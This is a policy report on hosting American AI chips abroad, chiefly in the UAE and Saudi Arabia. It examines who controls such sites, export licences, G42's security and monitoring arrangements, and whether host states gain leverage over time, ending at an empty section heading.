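# Hosting AI chips abroad under the owner's control, and what export controls can secure

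## Who controls a data centre in another country

An AI data centre is a building or campus that holds thousands of specialised chips and the power supply, cooling and network links they need. Developers use the chips to train AI models and then run them for customers. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips, and the US government restricts where they can be sent.

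Companies are placing many AI chips abroad. In May 2025, during a tour of the Gulf, President Trump announced a series of chip agreements. The equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year would go to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to media reports gathered in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, would build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with several American partners. Deliveries have run far behind the announcements. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

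Chip owners and the officials who back them respond to worries about such projects by promising that the owners will keep control. They say that an American company will run the site itself, or that walls and separate networks will keep the host's people out. How reliable that promise is depends on what such a company actually controls.

Companies build data centres abroad for several reasons. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the obstacles in the United States: grid connections that can take years, slow permits, and local opposition that has already led to county-level moratoriums on new data centres. Other governments offer energy, quick approval and subsidies, and the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds also invest in AI developers. A model also responds faster to users near its data centre. Covington's *Tips for US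 Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025) warns that Saudi and Emirati law may also require companies to store and process certain health, financial and government data locally. Training depends far less on location, so the argument for training abroad rests mostly on energy and money.

### The layers of control

Control of a data centre covers several powers, which different parties can hold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that a state with AI ambitions may be sovereign in some components and depend on foreign suppliers for others.

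Suppose a European drug maker rents computing time at a data centre in a Gulf state and uses an American developer's model there to search for new compounds. A different party could control each layer of the site.

| Layer | What its holder can decide | Holder in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Which laws, courts and police apply | The host state |
| Land and building | Who may occupy the halls, and on what terms | A local property company |
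| Electricity | Whether the machines have power | A regional utility |
| Chip ownership | Whether to sell, move or replace the chips | An American leasing fund |
| Operation | Who enters, who has administrator access, what runs | An American cloud company |
| Customers | Which computing jobs to submit | The European drug maker |
| Software | Who may use the model, and when it changes | A developer in California |
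| Future chip supply | Whether the site gets new chips | A chip designer, subject to US export licences |

No party in the table controls the site outright. The leasing fund owns the chips but may never have sent anyone to see them. The cloud company runs the data halls day to day, but it depends on the utility for power and on the property company for its lease.

The holders' powers also take effect at different speeds. A utility can shut down the site immediately. A refusal to supply new chips takes years to have an effect because AI chips last three to five years, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) note in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*. They still regard the threat of withholding future licences as Washington's strongest tool for making partners keep their word.

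Day to day, the operator's layer matters most. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that an operator can secure the building and its networks, record how much computing each customer uses, verify customers' identities, and cut off those who break the rules. An operator can probably also tell a large training run from ordinary use by looking at billing and hardware data. It cannot currently check finer details, such as what data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's own code and data.

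Real sites often have fewer holders than the example. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes a group in the UAE, G42, that holds several layers. Its subsidiary Khazna runs the data centre campuses, and its unit Core42 operates chips inside them. G42's biggest customer, Microsoft, is also an investor with a seat on G42's board.

### The main arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a foreign company owns and runs the site. The host state keeps its territorial powers and usually some control over the electricity, and the company controls nearly everything else. The big American cloud providers have long worked abroad through "regions", clusters of data centres that they manage themselves. Amazon Web Services (AWS) planned to open its first Saudi region in December 2026, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December*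 (2026). The same announcement included a different kind of project, up to 50 megawatts of capacity by 2028 together with Humain, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. One firm can thus have two arrangements in the same country that differ in who is in charge.

A foreign company can instead lease a hall on a local company's campus and fill it with its own chips. It runs the machines but depends on its landlord for the building and often for power, cooling and the outer fence. American companies may operate this way on the Abu Dhabi campus. According to reports in 2025, G42 would receive a fifth of the UAE's annual chip allowance, and the rest would go to American companies operating data centres on the campus. Just Security noted at the time that nobody had said what role G42 would have in managing or accessing the chips it did not own.

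If the local company also owns the chips, the foreign firm only rents computing capacity. Its contract may reserve thousands of chips for its exclusive use, but the local company's engineers maintain them. According to Just Security, US officials worried that if G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies rented portions of it, a single national project might one day take up all the chips on the site. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred joint ventures between American companies, or subsidiaries of the large American ones, arguing that Washington has more tools for dealing with a company it can hold responsible. They added that even American operators have limited visibility into how customers use their chips.

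An isolated facility is a site, or a section of one, that physical and electronic barriers separate from the host's staff and networks. A facility can be isolated under any of these forms of ownership. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) recommends isolation for governments that keep sensitive data abroad. Its version combines separate hardware and networks with confidential computing, which shields data from outsiders while the chips process it. Isolation changes who can reach the machines, but the site is still on the host country's land, connected to its power lines and subject to its courts.

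### Data embassies

A data embassy is an attempt to change territorial jurisdiction by agreement, so that one country's law governs what is inside a data centre in another. Estonia created the first, in Luxembourg, under a June 2017 agreement, because it had put most of its public administration online and feared losing it in an attack.

Luxembourg declared the premises of Estonia's data embassy "inviolable". According to Euronews (2019), no Luxembourg official, whether from the police, the army or the courts, may enter or access the data without Estonia's approval. Luxembourg supplies the premises in working order at an agreed lease cost and admits Estonia's authorised representative, under an agreement between the two countries posted in 2022 as *Luxembourg Info Agreement*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that the Vienna Convention, the treaty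 behind diplomatic immunity, does not extend to data embassies, so their protection comes from whatever the two states have agreed.

Gulf states have taken up the idea of data embassies to attract foreign customers. Computer Weekly reports that Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018 and that the UAE has made agreements with France and Italy. Bahrain's law allows foreign law to apply in designated cloud environments without a treaty, with approval case by case. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (January 2026) describes G42 offering its data centres to governments on similar terms.

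In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would create three kinds of "hub". A private hub would hold only a foreign state's data, under that state's law. An extended hub would let private operators host services, also under that state's law. A virtual hub would let a service provider serve its customers under the law of a designated foreign state. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* points out that the Council of Ministers could end any of these agreements "to protect the Kingdom's safety, national security, and sovereignty". The privileges would then last for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub. The draft had not become law by January 2026.

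Some commentators have proposed the data embassy model for American chips in the Gulf, so that US jurisdiction would apply to the data stored there. The model only partly fits that purpose. Estonia wanted a safe copy of its own records, whereas a large AI cluster needs constant power and a steady supply of new hardware. The Tony Blair Institute concedes that once a data embassy offers computing power at scale, the host's legal guarantees may not settle questions about embargoes, the provider's access, or how capacity is allocated. A guest would most want to rely on the host's guarantee during a national security dispute, but the Saudi draft would let the host withdraw it for reasons of national security.

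### What an export licence covers

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient for a particular use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for AI chips. A deal between heads of state does not replace a licence. In the same week as the Gulf announcements of May 2025, BIS issued guidance saying that the department still had to approve the deals, as Axios reported in *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025).

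The rules cover exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. An export takes a chip out of the United States. A re-export takes it from one foreign country to another, such as from the UAE to China. A transfer within a country changes the chip's user or use, though the chip may stay in the same city, as when an approved data centre sells its older machines to the local branch of a Chinese company. If the rules covered only exports, a front company in a permitted country could freely pass the chips on.

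Licences can also reach the operator's layer by setting conditions on what happens at the site. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors to G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. Conditions matter especially for remote access, the use of chips over a network without possessing them, because rules about shipments do not easily cover customers who rent computing time and receive no hardware. Washington used licence conditions to limit Chinese remote use of data centres in the UAE. Such conditions apply only where a licence is required. In Just Security's reading of the rule, those limits ended when the department moved the UAE to its list of favoured partners in July 2026.

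### How far American law reaches through operators

Governments can also exercise authority over the company that runs a data centre. International law recognises a state's authority over what happens on its territory and over its nationals, including companies, wherever they are. An American operator in Riyadh is therefore subject to both the Saudi and US governments. The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data in their control wherever it is stored, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work abroad, as Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains.

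Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, compiled a list of 775 data centre projects outside the United States to estimate how common this double authority is. They searched for projects in 193 countries by giving an AI search tool one standard question about "sovereign compute projects", used conventional searches where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand. The list covers 123 countries and about $360 billion of investment, includes planned sites as well as working ones, and stops in the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

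American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of all value and Chinese companies for 5%, nearly all of it inside China.

The paper then uses these figures to estimate the reach of US law. It starts with a market research firm's figure that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, then adds the American-run share of the rest, using investment value as a proxy for capacity. The total is 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%. The same calculation gives about 80% for AI data centres.

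The authors stress that these numbers are rough. They could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and American companies had about three quarters of the rest, so the true American share may well be higher than 48%. However, public information about Chinese data centres is limited, which tends to inflate the American share. Data collection also ended before the Gulf deals of 2025, which would add a lot of capacity under partly local ownership.

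The 76% is the share of computing over which Washington could claim authority. Richardson and colleagues caution that such a claim may not produce actual control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with other governments. A US order binds the American operator in Riyadh, but its staff there may be unable to carry it out if the Saudi government objects. On the last layer in the table above, the review found that every AI project with available chip information used American-designed chips, including projects with no American operator.

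### Enough control for what?

A chip owner has enough control for a given purpose if, with its home government's backing, it can achieve that purpose, or learn of a failure in time to act, without relying on the goodwill of anyone who would gain from the failure. Four purposes recur in the debate over chips abroad, and they have different requirements.

Preventing diversion means keeping the chips from any place, user or purpose that the licence does not allow. Much of this depends on physical security, inventory checks and the type of hardware. Brookings notes that a thief can carry off standalone processors such as Nvidia's H100, whereas the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal.

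Excluding barred customers is a separate task, because a chip can stay in its rack in Abu Dhabi while a Chinese military laboratory uses it through a shell company. This task falls to whoever approves accounts and monitors their use. People also disagree about whom to bar. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would stop Chinese customers from training advanced models on exported chips and from using the chips for military or intelligence work. They would not cut Chinese customers off from cloud services altogether, because they think the United States gains from Chinese dependence on foreign clouds.

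Model weights need the tightest security. They are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The owner still has the original, so counting the hardware won't detect the copying. An operator that accounts for every chip and customer could still lose the weights to one technician with the right password.

The fourth purpose concerns a crisis, such as a war, a seizure, or a dispute between the two governments. The owner may want to keep the site running, or may want above all to keep it out of hostile hands. The layers that matter most in a crisis are territory and electricity, which a foreign operator seldom controls. The two aims can conflict. If the owner sets the machines to shut down whenever they lose contact with headquarters, they become less useful to a captor, but a cut cable will also stop the service for every customer.

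## The case for operator-run and isolated facilities

Supporters of hosting chips abroad argue that control over the chips depends less on the country than on the company that runs the site. That company guards the building, approves the customers and monitors the machines, so in their view a well-run data centre in Abu Dhabi could be as secure as one in the United States.

Supporters differ over who can run such a site. Microsoft's approach relies on an American company that US courts and regulators can reach. But in October 2025, when Washington was approving chip exports to the UAE only for American companies, a G42 spokesperson said that G42 could safely house the most advanced chips and also own them, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). If G42 is right, the operator's procedures matter more than its nationality.

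US policy has moved towards G42's claim. The Commerce Department approved chips for G42 itself a month later. In July 2026 the department let G42, its unit Core42 and American companies in the UAE import AI chips without licences, as Freifeld reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

Accepting the claim means trusting G42, which has had ties to China. It once held stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly given Huawei technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. G42 says it gave up its Chinese investments in November 2023.

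Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, defended the company before a House committee in February 2026, saying that the government had done thorough due diligence and that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" when Washington raised concerns, according to a news report reposted on MEXC. The break with China is open to some doubt. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a January 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese investments reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, oversees Lunate and also chairs G42.

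### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

The main precedent for this kind of arrangement is a deal between Microsoft and G42. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a contract between the two companies, which developed it in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

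The agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards for physical and network security, exports and technology sharing, data handling, responsible use of AI, and "know your customer" checks on buyers (Microsoft, 2025). According to CSIS, the deal also reportedly forbids G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. G42 must ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries.

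A contract like this can outlast a change in export rules, which is an advantage over a licence. But Microsoft did not explain in either announcement who decides whether G42 has broken the terms, or what would happen if it had. Microsoft also has reasons to avoid a quarrel with G42, since it owns part of the company and expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029.

Export licences impose some of the same duties, which lets the US government enforce them. Microsoft says it won its licences largely through the work it did to meet their cybersecurity and national security conditions. It describes the safeguards behind its September 2025 licences as "updated and stringent" but gives no details. CSIS, which saw some of G42's documents, lists more specific requirements of US licences, including restrictions on dealing with companies on the Entity List (a US trade blacklist),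 inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring, and a duty to notify BIS of any failure to comply.

### How a controlled site is meant to work

G42 calls its set of controls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). When it won export approval in November 2025, it announced that the new chips would run under the RTE. AI Spectrum India republished the statement as *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*. G42 presents the controls described below as already in force.

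G42 built its newer data centres only with hardware from Western countries, to avoid Chinese backdoors, according to Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024). It stripped its older ones of every part with ties to China, even parts that weren't plugged in. G42 told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though a representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched the removal of Huawei equipment.

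G42 also keeps the computing halls physically separate from the building's other systems, including the security cameras and cooling. An intruder who took over a cooling controller, for example, should have no path from it to the servers. The computing systems use encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard.

G42 screens workers, visitors and customers, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the sites. Screened staff still need authorisation to enter a particular area or use a particular system. G42 based these rules on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, and told CSIS that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 of the controls. Continuous logs of what people do allow an investigator to trace a suspicious change to the account that made it.

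G42 also has to check its customers. If a start-up registered in Singapore wants to rent several thousand chips, for example, G42 has to establish who is behind the company and whether US rules bar it. G42's procedures call for extra care with customers who train frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

Once the start-up has access, G42 relies on telemetry, a constant stream of measurements from the machines. According to Semafor, G42 monitors changes in computing levels that might suggest a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. If the start-up had said it would run a small chatbot but then ran thousands of chips at full load for weeks, G42 would have grounds to question it or cut it off. A customer could make the pattern harder to see by splitting the work between several accounts or data centres.

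Encryption also limits what an operator can see at these sites. Core42 sells software that runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and encrypts customers' data so that foreign governments cannot read it. If a US court ordered Microsoft to hand over an Emirati hospital's records, Microsoft would have to comply, but the data would be unreadable without the key. This protects the hospital, but it also means that an operator looking for misuse may have to judge a customer by how much computing it uses, without seeing what the computing is for.

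Finally, the licence conditions that CSIS describes required G42, the operator, to notify BIS if it failed to comply. G42 also hired US Defense Department contractors to attack its defences and look for gaps. A reporting duty is weak because it depends on the operator discovering the problem and being willing to admit it.

### The common operating picture

In February 2026 G42 announced a "common operating picture", a system that would give the US government a more direct view. It would check where US chips are and who has physical control of them, and continuously show how G42 had deployed them and for what authorised purpose. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track the chips' work down to the token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes.

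With such a system, a US official could check that a chip licensed for Abu Dhabi was still there, without waiting for an inspection or for G42 to report a problem. The official could also see whether an approved customer was using it. Helberg told the House committee that the plan could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" about G42's clusters, as Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. That seems too strong, because token records could show how much computing the Singapore start-up's account had used, but not that the start-up was a front for a Chinese buyer. Finding that out would still depend on the customer checks.

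Accounts differ on how much of the system exists. G42's February announcement describes an "intent to develop and implement" it, and Helberg spoke of a voluntary pilot that the company had agreed to build. But in July, Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* as if the system were already giving US partners continuous visibility. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from her own embassy, is more cautious and describes G42 as "piloting" the system.

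A pilot may be running, but the location checks and token tracking still appear to be only planned for G42's sites as a whole. None of these accounts names a US agency that receives the data. G42 joined voluntarily, so it could presumably also scale the system back.

### Comparing foreign sites with American ones

The claim that a site in the UAE can match one in the United States has some outside support. In late 2024, four CSIS authors toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. They found the security consistent with ordinary industry practice and saw no evidence against the companies' account, though they could not fully verify it. The UAE government paid travel costs for some members of the delegation but did not fund the paper or have a say in its content. A tour can confirm that a site has guards and locked doors, but it can reveal much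 less about whether an administrator is misusing a password.

Semafor's reporter went further and suggested that American data centres might face a greater risk of a Chinese breach than Emirati ones, because G42 had to do so much to satisfy the US government. That is possible, but the article does not directly compare the two.

Matching American practice may also be too low a bar. CSIS points out that standard data centre security deals mainly with privacy and cybercrime rather than determined attacks by a state. It cites a RAND analysis which concluded that protecting model weights would require much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers in either country had at the time. An Emirati site could therefore be as safe as an American one and still lose a model to Chinese intelligence. This is already a practical concern because Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer models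 from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The UAE's supporters also point to its record with other sensitive technology. The embassy cites a 2009 agreement on civilian nuclear energy and the more than 15 years that GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker with Emirati backing, has spent making classified chips for the United States. GlobalFoundries makes those chips in New York and Vermont, so that work offers little evidence of how the UAE would treat American technology within its own borders. The nuclear programme is a better comparison because the reactors are in the UAE.

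Strict security also costs money. A G42 executive complained to CSIS that compliance had made its costs too high and that it was losing customers to rivals with looser controls. The executive wanted Washington to set one standard for companies everywhere. Until it does, G42 has a commercial reason to relax any voluntary control. This matters more since the July 2026 exemption removed the need for a licence. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, however, argues that the exemption will strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

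### What has arrived and what is running

The table compares the promised quantities with the confirmed deliveries as of early December 2026.

| Recipient | Announced or approved | Confirmed arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | The equivalent of 60,400 A100s, approved in September 2025 | The equivalent of 21,500 A100s, under earlier licences |
| G42 | A reported fifth of 500,000 chips a year; up to 35,000 GB300s approved in November 2025 | A first batch of unstated size |
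| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s approved in November 2025 | A first shipment of unstated size |
| American companies on the Abu Dhabi campus | Most of the other four fifths of the 500,000 | No separate figure |

Microsoft's figure of 60,400 is in equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. Its September 2025 licences are for GB300s, which are far more powerful, so it will receive many fewer actual chips. If all of them arrive, Microsoft's computing power in the UAE will be almost four times what its earlier licences allowed.

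G42 would reportedly receive 100,000 chips a year under the allowance. If these are chips like the GB300, the November 2025 approval covered about a third of one year's share. In May 2026, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba announced the first delivery but did not say how many chips it included (*Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). According to Just Security, disputes inside the Trump administration had held up the exports. The July 2026 exemption removed the licensing obstacle but did not guarantee deliveries.

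It is also unclear how many chips G42 had before then. Semafor reported in 2024 that the US had approved a sale to G42 that included a sizeable order of H100s. CSIS describes the chips approved that year as going to a Microsoft-operated facility. The difference matters because it bears on whether Washington was already trusting G42 with the hardware or was trusting Microsoft.

The largest project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that forms the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. It will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Khazna is developing it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Nvidia is to supply GB300 systems and Cisco the network security, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The Foundation for American Innovation calls OpenAI the main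 tenant and a "co-operator". That would put an American company partly in charge, but the term doesn't make clear whether OpenAI or G42 has the final say over access to the machines.

Stargate UAE is running late. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, promised that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). As late as July, Almheiri expected the campus to have 500 megawatts by the end of the year. Khazna finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts only in December (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026). The site was then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment before normal use (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

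A second site, a 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman, is at a similar stage. Khazna was preparing to hand it over in December 2026, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). Executives had told CSIS that it was for Microsoft. Khazna announced the project in October 2024 and expected construction to take 15 to 18 months.

The working examples are much smaller than the projects they are supposed to justify. The data centre that CSIS visited has about a fiftieth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity. A larger site needs more technicians, contractors and deliveries, all of which the operator has to check. According to Reuters, Iranian attacks may also lead officials to spread the rest of the 5-gigawatt project across several locations, which would mean more buildings to guard.

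### The argument about Chinese suppliers

Many supporters believe refusing the Gulf would give the market to China. Microsoft executives told CSIS that Chinese companies would have taken the opportunity in the UAE if Microsoft had not. One said Huawei was using America's slow approvals "to the extreme" to win Emirati officials back. An Emirati official conceded that Chinese technology was worse, but said the country had to get advanced technology from somewhere.

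Supporters add that an early lead would last. Once a hospital or bank has built its software on Microsoft's cloud, moving to Huawei's is expensive, and the products become more useful as more companies adopt them. A speaker at an industry dinner in June 2026 called this "stickiness", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (2026). Through their partnership, Microsoft and G42 also plan a data centre in Kenya and hope to sell similar services to governments across Africa and Central Asia before Chinese companies do.

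The size of the threat depends on how many chips China can export. CSIS concluded in January 2025 that US controls were limiting both the quality and the number of AI chips China could make, which would restrict its ability to replace American suppliers. The paper gives no figure for Chinese chip exports, and Chinese factories have had almost two years to expand since then.

Later evidence is indirect. In early 2026 the Trump administration was allowing sales of the H200, a less powerful Nvidia chip, to China. If Chinese companies still wanted American chips, their own suppliers were probably not meeting demand at home and would have had few chips to spare for the Gulf. But Beijing might still export some scarce chips to win an important customer, since it has been willing to go without foreign chips for the sake of its own industry. In 2025 it told companies not to buy a chip that Nvidia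 had designed for the Chinese market and increased port inspections to keep Nvidia shipments out, according to a Financial Times report cited by Semafor.

G42's behaviour in 2025 also suggests that the threat was not immediate. While it waited for US licences, it expanded its computing capacity in the United States and built relationships with the American companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. This is only limited evidence about what the UAE would do after a firm refusal, since a deal with Huawei would have damaged G42's chances of getting the licences. Other Emirati companies have worked with both Chinese and American suppliers. The state-owned telecoms company e&, for example, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that covered data centres, while also working with Microsoft.

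If China has little to offer, the United States can demand more in return for its chips. SemiAnalysis, which favoured the Gulf deals, expected strict security rules to deepen the region's reliance on American technology. One can also support hosting without accepting the market-share argument. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, a May 2025 commentary on the forum LessWrong, is open to an agreement that puts many data centres in the Gulf, provided it prevents diversion of the chips and their computing power. Its author sees little reason to worry about who sells the most chips.

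CSIS doubts that customers would be as locked in as Microsoft hopes. G42 has the money and engineers to switch, and has said it wants to "abstract the silicon away", meaning that its customers should not need to know or care whose chips they use. Emirati officials told CSIS they had chosen American AI mainly because they believed it was ahead. CSIS warns that if the United States lost its lead, the UAE could turn to Chinese companies, as it did for its 5G mobile networks.

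## The case that the host state has the last word

An operator with a data centre in Abu Dhabi needs the UAE government's continuing permission, whatever it does to secure the site. The government issues visas to engineers, lets shipments through customs and can change the law. Sceptics of hosting chips abroad therefore argue that an operator controls a data centre only as long as the host state lets it.

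Konstantin Pilz, then a semiconductor researcher at the US-based Special Competitive Studies Project, made an early version of this argument to the news site Transformer in late 2024. He warned that the more computing moves abroad, the less influence Washington has over whether people use it responsibly. The host country gains a say over copyright, safety rules and who can use the chips. *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, describes the same thing as an advantage for hosts. A government can regulate, inspect and bargain with a company more easily once that company has sunk money into its territory. Two of the three also helped write Just Security's July 2026 article on the UAE, so the two publications are not independent.

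### From construction to renegotiation

The argument starts with the owner's sunk costs. Before construction, a company can choose between Texas, Finland and Abu Dhabi, and governments compete for its investment. Once it has paid for halls, cooling and electrical equipment, it can't move them elsewhere. It could in principle ship the chips out, but it would need the host's permission and somewhere to run them. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) notes that a used H100 is useful only to someone with the power, cooling, networking and expertise to run it, and few companies have such spare capacity.

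Once a site is built, bargaining power shifts to the host. Suppose the site earns $600 million a year after running costs, and the company that owns it has no practical way to move it. If the host had imposed a special tax of $500 million a year before construction, the company would have built elsewhere. After construction, the same tax still leaves the company $100 million a year, which is more than it would get by abandoning the site.

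The host can therefore renegotiate promises it made to attract the investment, and its demands need not be about money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a host can require cloud providers to work with local partners, keep data in the country and share knowledge. It might also ask for its own engineers to administer part of the cluster, or for a favoured customer to get more capacity. The owner may decide that each request is easier to grant than to fight, and end up with much less control than it began with. Just Security listed harsher options in May 2025: the Gulf states could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips.

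A host with enough data centres could also put pressure on other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the power of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think that even a single-digit share of the world's computing supply could do real harm if its hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline. Brookings makes a looser comparison with Taiwan, where the world's advanced chipmaking is concentrated. If training clusters became similarly concentrated abroad, the United States might have to make new commitments to defend them.

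The Gulf is still far from that position. About three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. But CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that the Gulf states are becoming indispensable to the growth of AI, because American power grids and permitting can't keep up. If so, their leverage will grow with each new site.

### The obsolescing bargain

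The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and his theory became known as the "obsolescing bargain". As Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004), a multinational starts from a strong position because it can invest elsewhere and has skills that the host lacks, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has built its mine or wells, they become "hostages". If the project then earns more than anyone expected and the profits go abroad, the host comes to see the original terms as a bad deal. As local firms learn the business, the host also needs the company less. It then demands more, from higher taxes to ownership of the whole project.

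Abu Dhabi's oil industry followed much of this course. In 1939 the ruler granted a foreign consortium a 75-year concession, when nobody knew how much oil was there. Exports began in December 1963. The emirate won half the profits in 1965, took a 25% stake in January 1973 and raised it to 60% a year later. The foreign companies thus lost their majority about ten years after the first exports, with 40 years left on the concession. BP, ExxonMobil, Shell, Total and a smaller partner held the other 40% until the concession expired in January 2014 and the state oil company became the sole shareholder, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Old onshore concession ends in Abu Dhabi* (2014) reported.

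In The National's *Partnerships with private oil companies*, an Abu Dhabi business adviser stresses that the emirate honoured its agreements with oil companies and changed the terms by consent, while many of its neighbours nationalised. He adds that host governments now largely set the terms, because they have gained the expertise, money and geological knowledge that they lacked in 1939. His account is close to Vernon's, except that the terms changed without confrontation.

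Even after taking majority ownership, the emirate presumably still needed its partner companies to sell its oil. In October 1974 they agreed to buy back 80% of the state's share of the output for the last quarter of the year, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Abu Dhabi oil deal*.

Companies can also make it more expensive for the host to break a bargain. When Chile nationalised the American company Kennecott's copper mines in 1971, Kennecott received nearly full compensation because of alliances it had built in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, an American rival with no allies in Chile, got nothing. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal argue in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* that investment treaties can have a similar effect by limiting a host's freedom to change the terms. These remedies suit an investor who mainly wants its money back. Kennecott still lost its mines, and compensation would not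 help a chip owner retrieve stolen model weights or keep a Chinese military laboratory off the machines.

### Why a chip supplier may keep its leverage

Supporters of hosting can reply that an oil field stays valuable for decades, whereas data centres replace their chips every three to six years. A host that took over a data centre would soon need new chips, probably from American companies. It would also need software and up-to-date models. The Carnegie paper accepts this part of the reply, noting that an AI system in a local data centre will fall behind without continuing access to its provider. Oil companies had less leverage over Abu Dhabi, because its wells would keep producing once its own engineers could run them.

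Research on Vernon's theory gives the reply some support. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He measured a company's bargaining success by how much of the subsidiary it owned. In manufacturing, bargaining power did not inherently shift towards the host as it does in oil and mining. Hosts could gain power where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to the company's operations elsewhere. Where technology kept changing, the company's position weakened very slowly and could improve. Vernon had observed that a company could regain its early advantage when its industry's technology became more demanding.

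AI chips fit that pattern well, but the buildings around them do not. Eden and colleagues explain that manufacturers resist pressure partly because their investments tend to be smaller and easier to move than mines. A gigawatt campus is hardly smaller or easier to move than a mine. Kobrin's measure, ownership, is also a poor guide to operational control, because a host could gain that control without owning any chips.

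An operator that provides services has more to withhold than a company that only sells hardware. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants the US government to favour American-run cloud services when exporting to countries that are not close allies, partly because customers come to rely on these services. A host that expelled the operator would lose the operator's engineers, software updates and models. The expulsion would also alarm other foreign customers, which matters to a country that wants to sell computing abroad.

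### One cluster over six years

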